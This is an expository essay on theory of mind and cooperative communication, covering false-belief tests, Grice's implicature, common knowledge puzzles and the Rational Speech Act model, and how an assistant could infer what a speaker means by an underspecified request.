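# Theory of mind in cooperative communication and what it requires of machines

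## What a speaker leaves unsaid

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to others and to use these to predict what they will do. Psychologists took up the term in 1978, in a study of a chimpanzee, and later applied it to children. Philosophers of language had already arrived at the same capacity by considering what speakers leave unsaid. People who cooperate rarely say everything they mean, because they expect their partner to know some of it already and to work out the rest. Engineers who build machines that take instructions therefore need to give them some way to recover what the person left out.

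A manager writes to her assistant, "archive the report". The assistant, either a colleague or a piece of software, opens the folder and finds two reports, a draft from March and a final version that someone else in the office saved an hour ago.

Which file the assistant should archive depends on what she wants. She may want the draft out of the way or the final version kept safe. It also depends on what she believes about the files. If she has not opened the folder since yesterday, she thinks it holds one report, so "the report" can only mean the draft, whatever her purpose. Her beliefs about what the assistant can see matter too. If she knows about both files, has the final version open on her screen, and assumes the assistant can see the screen, she has no reason to add "the final one". But if the assistant sees only the folder, it lacks information she expected it to have.

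The words and the folder are the same in all these cases. Only the speaker's goal, her beliefs about the files and her beliefs about the assistant differ. Her beliefs about the assistant are her model of the listener, which consists of what she believes the listener knows, perceives, can do and will infer.

### Beliefs about the world and beliefs about beliefs

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, applying it to any individual that attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them yields predictions about behaviour. They showed an adult chimpanzee videotapes of a human actor facing a problem (bananas out of reach, a locked cage, a broken heater) and then offered it photographs, one of which showed a solution,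 such as a stick or a key. The chimpanzee consistently chose the right photograph, and Premack and Woodruff took this as a sign that it understood the actor's purpose. The task hardly tested whether it understood beliefs, since a subject could choose correctly without considering what the actor believed about the cage or the heater.

Psychologists separate belief from goal with the false-belief test, in which one party misses something that the other has seen. Leslie (2000) describes the best-known version. Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is away, Ann moves the marble to a box. A child who has watched this must predict where Sally will look. Leslie points out that the child has to consider both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. A child who considers only where the marble really is will point to the box.

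Sally's belief is a first-order belief, which means it is about the world. A second-order belief is about what somebody believes or knows, as in "she thinks that he thinks the shop is shut". Huemer, Perner and Leahy (2017), in *Mental files theory of mind*, tested children on both with a single story. Max puts an object into one box and goes away, the experimenter moves it to another box, and Max comes back. The first-order question is what Max will say if someone asks him where the object is. The second-order question is what he will say if someone asks whether he *knows* where it is. He will say yes because he thinks that he knows, and a child must attribute this second-order belief to him to see that. Each of the 129 children, aged 35 to 86 months, heard two such stories. Twenty-seven failed the first-order question both times, 70 passed it at least once but failed the second-order question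 both times, and 32 passed both kinds of question. The mean ages of the groups were 51, 67 and 74 months, in line with earlier findings that children master second-order questions about two years after first-order ones.

Max's second-order belief was about his own knowledge, whereas the manager's is about the assistant's knowledge, and the assistant itself has to work out what she believes.

### Meaning something and conveying more

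The British philosopher Paul Grice made beliefs about other people's beliefs part of the definition of meaning, so they matter even to an ordinary request. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) describes ways of producing a belief without telling anyone anything. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder may get the detective to suspect its owner, but he has not meant anything by the handkerchief. It is also not enough for the audience to recognize what the man intends. If he shows a husband a photograph of the husband's wife with an admirer, it will make the husband suspicious whether or not he understands why he is being shown it. A drawing of the same scene is different, because it will persuade the husband only if he thinks the man is trying to inform him and not just doodling.

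Grice defines meaning something by an utterance as intending it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. "Utterance" includes gestures, and the effect can be an action. A policeman who stops a car by waving relies on the driver recognising what he wants, whereas one who stops it by standing in its way does not. A manager who tells an assistant "Archive the report" also relies on recognition, since the file moves only if the assistant recognises what the manager wants it to do.

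The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) sets out several counterexamples that philosophers have found to Grice's account. In one, Rachel asks the name of an acquaintance and Roger answers "Rose", expecting the name to jog her memory regardless of what she thinks he intends. A broader worry is that people seem to understand plain sentences at once, without any reasoning they could notice. On the encyclopedia's reading, Grice was describing how speakers and hearers could reason, not necessarily how they do. The worry therefore matters more in psychology than in engineering, because the builder of a machine needs a procedure that arrives at the right interpretation, whether or not people get there by the same steps.

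In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) examined what people convey beyond their words. He observed that talk is mostly a joint effort with some accepted direction, and that each party expects the other to contribute what that direction requires at each stage. He called this the cooperative principle and grouped more specific maxims under it: speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity), say nothing they believe to be false or lack evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear (Manner).

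Grice gives the example of a driver beside a stranded car who says he is out of petrol. A passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. This remark would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought that the garage was open, or at least might be, and that it had petrol to sell, so he conveys this without saying it. Grice calls what a speaker conveys in this way an implicature. The speaker can cancel it without contradicting himself by adding that he does not know whether the garage is open.

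An implicature depends on the speaker's model of the hearer. By Grice's definition, the speaker must think that the hearer can work out the missing step, and must expect the hearer to think that the speaker thinks so. The relevant background must also be in their common ground, meaning that both have it and know or assume that they share it. A passer-by who doubted that the driver knew what garages sell would have had to say more.

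Grice had a modest kind of cooperation in mind. He noted that two people mending a car share an aim for the moment, even if each hopes to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. Speakers can also break a maxim without signaling it, and a hearer who still assumes cooperation is then liable to form a false belief.

The manager's phrase "the report" could refer to either of two files, so by the maxim of Quantity she has said too little. Grice discusses a similar case in which a man is asked by a friend where C lives and answers "Somewhere in the South of France". The friend can infer that the man knows nothing more exact. An assistant that takes the manager to be cooperative can explain the missing detail in the same way. She may think that there is only one report, or that the assistant has enough information to tell which one she means. Both explanations are consistent with the maxims,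 so to choose between them the assistant needs some measure of how likely each one is.

### Working back from an action to a goal

Bayes' rule provides the measure. In words, the probability of an explanation after the evidence depends on how probable it was beforehand and on how strongly it would have led one to expect that evidence. For a person's goal and an action that somebody has observed, the rule is

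P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

where the upright bar reads "given". P(goal) is the prior probability, before the observation. P(action) is the sum of P(action | goal) × P(goal) over all the goals under consideration, and dividing by it makes their probabilities add up to one.

That leaves P(action | goal), the chance that someone with this goal would do this thing. Inverse planning supplies it. A planner starts with a goal and looks for a good action; the observer goes the other way and asks which goal would make the observed action a sensible choice. But people do not always pick the best action, and one false step should not rule out a goal for good. The usual remedy is to assume noisy rationality, on which better actions are exponentially more likely:

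P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing the expression by its sum over all the actions open to the person gives probabilities. The parameter β sets how strongly the choice depends on value. When β = 0, every action is equally likely, and when β is large, the person almost always takes the best one. Only differences in value matter, because the odds between two actions are exp(β × the difference in their values).

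Suppose a woman stands in a corridor, five steps from a printer on her right and five from a coffee machine on her left. Let the value of a step be minus the length of the shortest route to her goal that begins with it. If she wants the printer, that route is five steps if she starts right and seven if she starts left, so with β = 1 the odds that she goes right are e² to 1, a probability of 0.88. If she wants coffee, the probability that she goes right is 0.12. An observer who thought the two goals equally likely will therefore assign a probability of 0.88 to the printer after one step to the right, and 0.98 after two. With β = 0.25 these probabilities fall to 0.62 and 0.73, because her steps are more erratic and so are weaker evidence of her goal. The result also depends on the prior. If she fetches coffee four times as often as she prints, then at β = 1 a single step to the right raises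 the probability of the printer from 0.20 to 0.65.

Now suppose that somebody swapped the two machines over the weekend and she has not heard. She wants to print, so she walks to the right, where the printer used to be. An observer who knows about the swap, and assumes that she does too, will judge her steps by where the machines are now. After two steps he is 98 per cent sure that she wants coffee, and each further step makes him surer. Bayes' rule cannot correct his mistake, because he, when applying it, used the actual value of each step instead of its value as she sees it. Sally's walk to the basket would mislead him in the same way, and he would conclude that she did not want the marble.

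*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) extended inverse planning from actions to requests. In its small grid mazes, a human player and a robot work together so that the human can pick up one of four coloured gems. Keys open doors of their own colour. In one maze, the human can walk straight to the green gem, while the other three gems and the robot are behind a red door and a blue door. The human asks, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The question doesn't mention a gem, but it makes two of the four unlikely. A player who wanted the green gem would need no help, and one who wanted the red gem would have asked for the red door, which is closer to it. That leaves the yellow and blue gems, and an observer has to use the players' later moves to tell which one the human wants.

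The model scored moves by noisy rationality and requests by the probability that the language model GPT-3 gave each sentence, given the robot's part in the plan. Ying and colleagues compared the results with the judgements of 120 people who watched the scenes, half of them with the request and half without. The correlation between the model's judgements and people's was 0.97 with requests and 0.93 without. At the start, people who had read the request gave the true goal an average probability of 0.51. Those who had not gave it 0.23, which is about chance for four gems. By the end, both groups were above 0.9. The model fit best overall at a setting equivalent to β = 1 and fit worse when it was set to assume a lot of noise, which suggests that people expect others to act fairly sensibly, with some mistakes.

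These are strong results for a simple rule, though the mazes made its task easy. Ying and colleagues modeled the human and robot as a single mind with one goal and one plan, and the planner worked from the maze's true state. They concede that the shared plan is an odd assumption, because partners who already share a plan have no reason to talk about it. In a fuller model, they write, each partner would have beliefs about the goal, the speaker would choose her words to reduce the listener's uncertainty, and the listener might take that into account. They also found that the inferences could be sensitive to small departures from good play, such as a human standing idle for a few turns.

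Their model thus infers what the speaker wants but assumes that she is right about the maze and that what she thinks the robot can see makes no difference. These assumptions do little harm when everything is in plain view, but they are less safe when several people can change an office folder. Without them, the machine must infer what the person wants, what she believes about the situation, and what she thinks the machine can see. With only two possibilities for each, the assistant already has eight combinations to weigh when the manager makes a three-word request. Assuming too much can make a machine confidently wrong, like the observer in the corridor, but without any assumptions it may never have enough evidence to act. Which of the three unknowns must a machine infer, and when may it take one of them for granted?

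## Common ground, or what both parties take to be shared

The manager's request to archive "the report" can fail even when she and the assistant know the same things about the folder. Suppose both have seen the draft and the final version, but she thinks the assistant has seen only the draft. She then means the draft when she says "the report", because she expects the assistant to think of that file alone. An assistant that considers only what they both know can't tell which of the two files she means.

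### Knowing, and knowing that others know

Geurts (2024) compares two ways of passing on news. Betty can email Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then send Barney the same message, or she can send one email to both of them. Either way, both men know that she is coming. But Fred can simply ask Barney, "Where shall we take her?" only after the joint email, because the separate emails give neither man any sign that the other knows.

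People have mutual knowledge of a fact when each of them knows it, so the separate emails are enough. They have second-level mutual knowledge when each also knows that they all know it, third-level when each knows that the second level holds, and so on. A fact is common knowledge only if they have mutual knowledge of it at every level. In *Meaning* (1972), Schiffer wrote this out for two people as an infinite list: A knows that p, B knows that p, A knows that B knows that p, B knows that A knows that p, and so on. He called the whole list "mutual knowledge", as some writers on language still do.

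In *Convention* (1969), Lewis had already asked what gives people common knowledge. His answer was a state of affairs, G, that meets three conditions: everyone has reason to believe that G holds, G indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe this, and G indicates to everyone that p. Betty's joint email is such a G, since each man has it in front of him, it shows both addresses, and it states that she is coming. Each can work out as many levels as he likes from it, provided he assumes the other reasons as he does. But Lewis's conditions only give people reasons to believe each level, whether or not they have worked through them, whereas Schiffer's list describes what the two people actually know.

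Stalnaker adapted the idea to conversation. In 1978 he defined a speaker's presuppositions as what she takes to be the common ground, which the participants treat as their common knowledge. He later made "treat as" precise by defining a proposition as common ground if everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Accepting something is weaker than believing it. Two colleagues who both doubt that a deadline will hold can still plan their week around it, and while they do, it is part of their common ground that the deadline will hold. Common ground can therefore contain falsehoods, which common knowledge cannot. The parties can also be mistaken about what is in it, and may talk for some time before a remark exposes the mismatch.

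### The film at the Roxy

Clark and Marshall asked in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981) how much of this hierarchy an ordinary phrase requires. In their example, a cinema called the Roxy is showing a different Marx Brothers film each night. Ann asks Bob, "Have you ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight?" She means *Monkey Business*, and she is right that it is showing. Whether Bob understands her depends on which edition of the newspaper each of them has seen, and on whether each has seen the other reading it.

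Suppose first that Ann and Bob read the early edition of the newspaper together, which lists *A Day at the Races*. After Bob leaves, Ann sees the late edition, which corrects the listing to *Monkey Business*. If she then mentions "the movie that's showing" to Bob, her description is accurate, but he will think of *A Day at the Races*. To use the phrase successfully, Ann must know that Bob knows which movie is showing.

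Now suppose that Bob sees the correction too and circles it in red. Ann later finds his circle, but he cannot know that she has seen the late edition. Both know which film is on, and Ann knows that Bob knows. But Bob believes that she has seen only the early edition, so he will probably take her to mean *A Day at the Races*. So Ann must also know that Bob knows that she knows which film is on.

In the next version, Ann marks the correction and watches unseen as Bob finds her mark. Bob now knows that she knows about the correction, but he doesn't know that she saw him find it, so he believes she thinks he is relying on the early edition. He may conclude that she chose her words for someone who would think of *A Day at the Races*, and that she means that film. Clark and Marshall add another version, in which Bob watches Ann find his red circle and she sees him in a mirror without his noticing.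 They argue that the phrase can be misunderstood even then, and that the same method can produce a new example for any finite number of levels.

The first two failures are hard to deny. The later ones are less certain, because a Bob who knows that Ann has read the correction also has a good reason to think that she means the film she knows is on. Clark and Marshall need the failures to continue all the way up, since their paradox rests on four assumptions that cannot all be true:

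1. Ann ordinarily tries to refer to things in such a way that Bob will not pick the wrong one or have to ask which she means.
2. To do this, she must make sure of every one of the infinitely many conditions.
3. Checking each condition takes some time or mental capacity, however little.
4. Ann produces the phrase within a few seconds.

Clark and Marshall considered the third and fourth assumptions too secure to give up. Weakening the first would mean that people check only a few levels and repair the occasional misunderstanding when the listener looks puzzled. Misunderstandings would be rare, because if the fourth level holds, the levels above it very probably do too. Clark and Marshall thought that people sometimes do this but doubted that it was the normal method. Any statement more complex than the fourth-level one, they wrote, can be "obliterated by one glass of decent sherry". They also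 cited a study in which no more than half of the twelve-year-olds could describe cartoons of one person thinking about what another thinks about him, although children of six to eight seem to use "the" correctly much of the time. The study is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may have tested the ability to describe such thoughts more than the ability to have them. When Huemer and colleagues asked children only to predict an answer, those who managed a second-order belief were about six on average.

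### Shared knowledge from a shared scene

Clark and Marshall's better argument concerns evidence. Reading the correction together is the obvious way for Ann to become convinced that Bob knows that she knows which film is on. But that event supports the fourth level, and the hundredth, just as well as the third. Someone with such evidence doesn't need to check the levels one at a time, so the second assumption can be dropped.

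They illustrate this with a candle on a table between Ann and Bob, each of whom can see the other looking at it. Ann knows that there is a candle. She assumes that Bob is looking at the same time as she is, paying attention, and rational, so she knows that he knows it too. Bob, if rational, will conclude the same about her, so she knows that he knows that she knows. Because she could continue this reasoning indefinitely, she doesn't need to work through every step. Her memory can hold the single entry "Bob and I both know this, and we both know all of this" instead of an endless list.

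The candle is the purest case of what they call copresence, in which the speaker, the listener and the thing are openly present together. Other grounds give weaker evidence, so the speaker has to make further assumptions.

| Grounds | Example | What the speaker assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Being present together | "This candle", as both look at it | They look at the same time, pay attention and are rational |
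| Earlier talk | "I bought a candle. The candle cost me plenty." | As above, and the listener understood and remembers the first mention |
| Something associated with either | "I bought a candle, but the wick had broken off." | As above, and both know that candles have wicks |
| Community membership | "George Washington" | Both know that they belong to the same community, and everyone in it knows the name |

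A speaker can refer to something that is not yet common ground. Ann can ask Bob to pass the salt before he has noticed any, because her request prompts him to look for it. For this to work, they must already share enough for him to work out what she is referring to.

An assistant that watches the manager's screen during a call, with her knowledge, is in Bob's position at the table. An assistant that reads the folder through a connection she never sees may know everything she knows about the files, but no event has made that knowledge common ground. Clark and Marshall noticed how early programs avoided this difficulty. In Winograd's 1972 language-understanding program, the person giving commands knows whatever the simulated robot knows, and the program does not allow for the possibility that the robot knows more. The shared mind in Ying and colleagues' model of the gem mazes has much the same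 effect.

### Why confirmations fall short

People who cannot meet send messages and confirm them. Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) shows the limits of such confirmations. This version uses simple payoffs and the probabilities in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. A concert is off with probability 0.51 and on with probability 0.49. Lizzi learns whether it is on, and she and Joanna must each decide whether to go. Each gets 0 for staying at home. Each gets 2 for going if the concert is on and the other goes too, and −4 for going otherwise.

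If the concert is on, Lizzi's computer automatically emails Joanna's. Joanna's computer confirms, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has probability ε, say 0.01, of being lost. Each woman then sees how many messages her own computer has sent.

If Joanna has received nothing, either the concert is off (probability 0.51), or it is on and the first message got lost (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). She is 99 per cent sure that it is off, so she stays at home.

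In the next case, Lizzi knows that the concert is on, and her computer has sent one message but received no reply. Either her message got lost, which has probability ε, or it arrived and the reply got lost, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. Given that no reply came, the first is slightly more likely, with a probability of 1/(2 − ε), or 0.5025. If her message got lost, Joanna has received nothing and stays at home. Even if Joanna were certain to go in the other case, Lizzi's expected payoff from going would be 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 4, or about −1, so she stays at home too.

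If Joanna has received one message, confirmed it and heard nothing more, she knows that the concert is on. But the chance that her confirmation got lost is again just over half, and in that case Lizzi would be in the position just described, so Joanna stays at home too. The same reasoning applies to any number of messages. A more reliable connection does not help, since the chance, 1/(2 − ε), is above one half however small ε is. The exchange has stopped, so some message got lost, and it is always more likely to be the last one a player sent than the reply to it.

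Each message adds a level of knowledge. With the first, Joanna knows that the concert is on. With her reply, Lizzi knows that Joanna knows, and with the next message Joanna knows that Lizzi knows that she knows. But whoever sent the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so any finite exchange stops at a finite level. If the two women had common knowledge that the concert was on, each could sensibly go, expecting the other to go too.

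Few people would stay at home after a dozen confirmations. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017) makes this point with an older version of the puzzle, in which two generals can beat an enemy only if they attack together and can communicate only by messengers who may not get through. Lederman imagines the generals explaining to their queen that they didn't attack because seventeen messages were too few. He also cites experiments on close variants of the puzzle, in which many people choose the equivalent of attacking after finitely many messages.

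Lederman attributes the problem to an unstated assumption that the players have a common belief in each other's rationality. The argument starts with a Joanna who has received no messages, and each further step requires one more level of certainty about how the other general will reason. A general who has received several messages can think that any sensible person would attack by now, which makes attacking his best choice too. Lederman constructs models in which both generals are rational, each believes that the other is, and such beliefs continue for any chosen finite number of levels. In these models, the generals can attack after a finite number of messages. On his account, a confirmation is useful mainly as evidence of what the partner will do.

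Still, people do not treat a chain of messages as equal to an open announcement. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people imagined themselves as hunters who could catch large quarry only if they turned up together. More of them risked going after it when a public smoke signal had announced it than when a series of one-way messages had.

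### Whether people have common knowledge or need it

Several critics think the trouble lies in the concept itself. In the chapter *Common Ground* (1996), Clark called the best-known representation of common ground, the infinite list, psychologically impossible. Lederman replies that people know infinitely many things without effort, for example that there is not exactly one unicorn, not exactly two, and so on. The list's length is therefore not an objection by itself.

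Sperber and Wilson, in *Relevance* (1986), objected that people can never be sure they have mutual knowledge in Schiffer's sense, because two people who look at the same scene may notice different things. They proposed a weaker notion. A fact is manifest to someone if she can represent it mentally and accept it as true or probably true, even if she has not yet thought of it. Facts are mutually manifest to two people if they are manifest to both, and it is also manifest to both that they share them. When a fire alarm sounds in an office where two colleagues sit facing each other, it is mutually manifest that the alarm has gone off, even before either has considered what the other heard. Mutual manifestness still has endless levels, since it is manifest to each person that the fact is manifest to the other, and so on, but this is harmless because, like Lewis's reasons to believe, it concerns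 only what people could work out.

The logician Richmond Thomason regards the worry about certainty as a form of scepticism, which needs a philosophical answer but no change to the technical concept. That seems right as far as it goes, since people still use the word "know" even though almost anything they claim to know might turn out to be false.

Lederman (2017) raises a more specific objection in *Uncommon Knowledge*. Two perfect reasoners, Roman and Columba, are on a game show. The hosts first bring out a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, as a test, and then replace it with another sailboat whose mast is 300 cm tall. The players can see the boat and each other's faces. If the new mast is taller than the test mast and both players press a button, each wins $1,000. Otherwise, anyone who pressed pays $100. The new mast is plainly taller, so both players should clearly press.

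Perception varies a little from person to person, however, and both players know it. Lederman assumes a variation of 3 per cent, roughly the height difference at which people correctly pick the taller of two objects about 80 per cent of the time. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 291 cm tall to Columba. If it does, then for all she knows it looks about 282 cm tall to him. Each further level lowers the figure by another 3 per cent. After 37 levels it is 0.97³⁷ × 300, or about 97 cm, which is less than the height of the test mast. So at the 38th level Roman and Columba lack mutual knowledge that the mast is the taller one, and they therefore lack common knowledge of it. The argument assumes that both players have unlimited powers of reasoning, so it applies as much to an account based only on what people could work out as it does to Schiffer's list.

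The weak point in the argument is its premise about perception. The premise must hold at every height on the way down, and both players must know that it does, know that the other knows it, and so on. A defender of common knowledge could stop the descent by showing that the premise fails at a single step. Lederman concedes that ordinary people seldom if ever have such detailed shared information about each other's eyesight. He claims to have shown only that the usual reason for believing in common knowledge is mistaken, not that common knowledge never occurs.

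Another defence replaces knowledge with high probability, so that people need only think a fact very likely, think it very likely that the others do, and so on. Paternotte, in *Being realistic about common knowledge*, formalizes Lewis's account in a way meant to suit people with limited minds, and shows that the result is equivalent to this probabilistic common belief. Lederman replies that the theorems that make such belief useful assume common certainty about other matters, such as the payoffs, and that his argument undermines common certainty too. His reply counts against those theorems but leaves open whether probabilistic common belief describes well what people rely on.

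Lederman also doubts that people need common knowledge. Roman should press if he knows that Columba will, and he can know this from experience, just as people know how to turn a doorknob they have never seen. When an outcome is obviously best for everyone and people have checked that they are looking at the same thing, they tend to do their part. Conversation may require more, because the listener has to work out what the speaker's words refer to. Lederman suggests that a low level of mutual knowledge, perhaps only the second, could serve as common ground in conversation.

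In the first study by De Freitas and colleagues, participants read stories in which two neighbours either saw a car crash together or each learned of it more privately, then rated how certain they were that the characters held beliefs about each other's beliefs. When the characters had witnessed the crash openly, mean certainty was 87.7 per cent that they knew of the event itself, and 76.2, 74.1 and 72.5 per cent at two, four and six levels of embedding. Certainty was much lower at the deeper levels when the characters had learned of the event privately. Participants also judged whether beliefs of any depth would be justified, and 63.3 per cent of the answers were yes when the event was public. When one character had learned of it without the other's knowledge, 23.3 per cent were still yes, although that was the wrong answer.

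These results fit Clark and Marshall's proposal well. People seem to treat openness as a single feature of a situation and to infer the levels from it when asked. The study does not show that they do this during a conversation, when nobody asks, and Lederman could accept all of its figures, since they concern what people attribute to characters in a story. Neither Clark and Marshall nor Lederman expects anyone to reason through infinitely many levels. A machine could reasonably do the same by recording whether something reached both parties openly and, when it did not, separately tracking who knows what for a level or two.

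### Common ground as something people build

A speaker may have to guess in advance what she and her listener share, but in conversation she can also find out. *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) compares talk to a piano duet, in which two players must agree on the piece and also keep time with each other. Speakers likewise have to update their common ground from moment to moment. Grounding means checking and confirming that a message has been understood. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener gives evidence that he has understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. A nod or an "uh-huh" can be enough, as can a reply that makes sense only if he has understood. If the evidence is missing or shows a misunderstanding, one of them starts a repair.

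People seek more evidence that they have been understood when a mistake would be serious and when the evidence is easy to get. Someone who dictates a phone number wants to hear it repeated, but wouldn't expect that for a remark about the weather. A listener in the same room can show confusion by frowning, but a correspondent has to write a message. If an assistant archives a file without indicating which one it chose, the manager can't notice a mistake and correct it.

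Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) showed that as partners build common ground, they need fewer words to refer to the same things. A screen separated the partners in each of eight pairs of students. Both partners had the same 12 cards, each showing a tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces that vaguely resembles a person. One partner, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put the cards in the same order as the director's. They could talk as much as they liked, and they did the task six times with the cards in a new order each time. Directors used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 in the sixth. One director first described a figure as someone ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the end called it "the ice skater".

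Practice alone could shorten the descriptions, but the short name would have been useless at the start. It worked later because the matcher had accepted the longer description, often after asking questions or making suggestions, and both people knew this. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concluded that the two people produce a reference together, and that the speaker's first phrase is only a proposal.

If such names rest on what two people have accepted, they should be specific to that pair. Brennan and Clark tested this in *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation* (1996). Speakers first saw sets of pictures with several shoes, so they needed a name like "the loafer" to pick one out. Brennan and Clark then removed the other shoes, so that "the shoe" would have been enough. Speakers often kept using "the loafer" with the partner who had accepted it, although it was now more specific than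 Grice's maxim of Quantity calls for. They were more likely to go back to "the shoe" with a new partner. Brennan and Clark called the agreement a conceptual pact, a temporary and flexible understanding between two people about how to think of an object.

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) studied what a new partner must have done to share in such an agreement. On their account, an understanding enters the common ground when speaker and listener both accept that the listener has understood. A director who changed partners could keep using short descriptions with someone who had openly sat in on the earlier rounds, but had to start again with someone who had been absent. A machine that has read the transcript of a conversation fits neither case, because it knows the names the others settled on but they may not know that it does.

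Pacts between pairs do not explain how a whole community comes to share a word. Hawkins and colleagues, in *From Partners to Populations* (2023), proposed a model that covers both. A speaker in their model is unsure what each partner will take a word to mean, and she learns from each partner's responses. She also treats partners as members of one community who resemble each other to some degree. In symbols,

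P(θ, φ₁, φ₂, … | data) ∝ P(θ) × P(φ₁ | θ) × P(data₁ | φ₁) × P(φ₂ | θ) × P(data₂ | φ₂) × …

where φ₁ is what the first partner takes the words to mean, data₁ is what has passed between the speaker and that partner, and θ is what is typical of the community. Evidence from one partner tells the speaker most about that partner. It also shifts her estimate of θ a little, and through θ it changes what she expects of strangers.

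Suppose a speaker thinks "the ice skater" is equally likely to be a natural name for the figure, which nine in ten people would understand at once, or an odd one, which only one in ten would. She expects her first partner to understand it with probability 0.5. If he does, the probability that the name is natural rises to 0.9, and she expects a second partner to understand it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If the second partner also understands, the probability for a third is 0.89. She can be nearly certain that the first partner will understand the name again, because he already has.

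The model therefore predicts that speakers will return to longer descriptions when they change partners, but less so with each change. Hawkins and colleagues found this pattern in small groups whose members played the tangram game with one partner after another. The model alone does not determine which words a speaker should choose given what she expects of her partner, so Hawkins and colleagues borrowed from models in which speaker and listener each reason about how the other will reason.

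## How speakers and listeners reason about each other

*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) turned Grice's account of what a listener can work out into a calculation, which researchers now call the Rational Speech Act model. The listener infers which meaning would have led the speaker to choose her words, and the speaker chooses them by predicting how a listener would interpret them. Each step seems to need the result of the other first, so the calculation starts from an imaginary listener who takes every word literally.

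### From literal words to intended objects

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, write the model as three equations. For a speaker who wants to point out one object with one word, they are:

Literal listener: L₀(object | word) ∝ P(object) × truth(word, object)

Speaker: S₁(word | object) ∝ exp(α × [ln L₀(object | word) − cost(word)])

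Pragmatic listener: L₁(object | word) ∝ P(object) × S₁(word | object)

The truth term is 1 if the word fits the object and 0 otherwise, so the literal listener only rules out the objects that don't fit. The speaker follows noisy rationality, with α in place of β. She values a word more if it is more likely to lead the literal listener to the right object, and less if it takes effort, for instance because it is long. The last equation applies inverse planning to the choice of a word. Its listener is pragmatic, meaning he interprets words on the assumption that the speaker chose them to inform him.

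Scontras and colleagues work through a scene from Frank and Goodman's study, with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may say "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". All three objects are equally likely targets, saying a word takes no effort, and α is 1, so the speaker chooses each word with probability proportional to the literal listener's chance of picking the right object after hearing it.

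Suppose the speaker means the blue circle. The literal listener would always pick it on hearing "circle" but only half the time on hearing "blue", so the speaker says "circle" twice as often as "blue". If she means the blue square, "blue" and "square" work equally well.

| What the speaker means | "blue" | "square" | "circle" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
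| Green square | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares the two entries in that column. The probability that the speaker means the blue square is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the literal listener. The square is more likely because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's equation contains versions of three of Grice's maxims. The speaker says nothing false (Quality), prefers words that leave fewer objects open (Quantity) and avoids words that take more effort to produce (Manner). The listener's prior expectations can outweigh what he infers from her choice of word. If he already thought she was more than one and a half times as likely to mean the circle as the blue square, he would take "blue" to mean the circle.

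Frank and Goodman tested the speaker's half of the model and the listener's half on different people. According to the paper's supplementary materials, 745 participants recruited online each saw one set of three objects, which varied in two of three features (colour, shape and texture). One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object. Another bet on which object a speaker meant by a given word. The remaining participants were told only that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, and their bets measured how much each object stood out, which served as P(object).

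With α set to 1, the model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the average bets about speakers' words and at 0.99 with the average bets about what speakers meant. How much an object stood out did not by itself predict the listeners' bets (a correlation of 0.19).

Part of this success comes from easy predictions, such as that nobody will bet on a green object after hearing "blue". When Frank and Goodman left out predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation for listeners fell to 0.87. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* later found that only about 17 per cent of the trials required the kind of inference that separates the blue square from the blue circle. Follow-up studies that focused on such trials found little evidence of that inference. The experiment therefore supports the model as a summary of many scenes better than it supports the step from 0.5 to 0.6.

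### What the speaker can see

So far the speaker has seen everything the listener sees. Now suppose a screen hides the circle from the speaker, so only the listener knows about it. Neither Frank and Goodman nor Scontras and colleagues work out this case, so the figures that follow are new calculations from their equations. If the listener knows about the screen, "blue" means the blue square with probability 1, because the speaker can't mean an object she doesn't know about.

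Now suppose he gives even odds that she can see the circle.

1. If she sees all three objects, she means each a third of the time. The probability that she means the blue square and says "blue" is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. For the circle it is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.
2. If she sees only the two squares, suppose that she means each half the time. As far as she knows, "blue" fits one object and "square" fits two, so she says "blue" for the blue square with probability 2/3. The probability that she means it and says "blue" is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.
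3. Each case has probability 1/2. The total for the blue square is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, and the total for the circle is 1/18.
4. The probability of the blue square is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/18) = 9/11, or 0.82.

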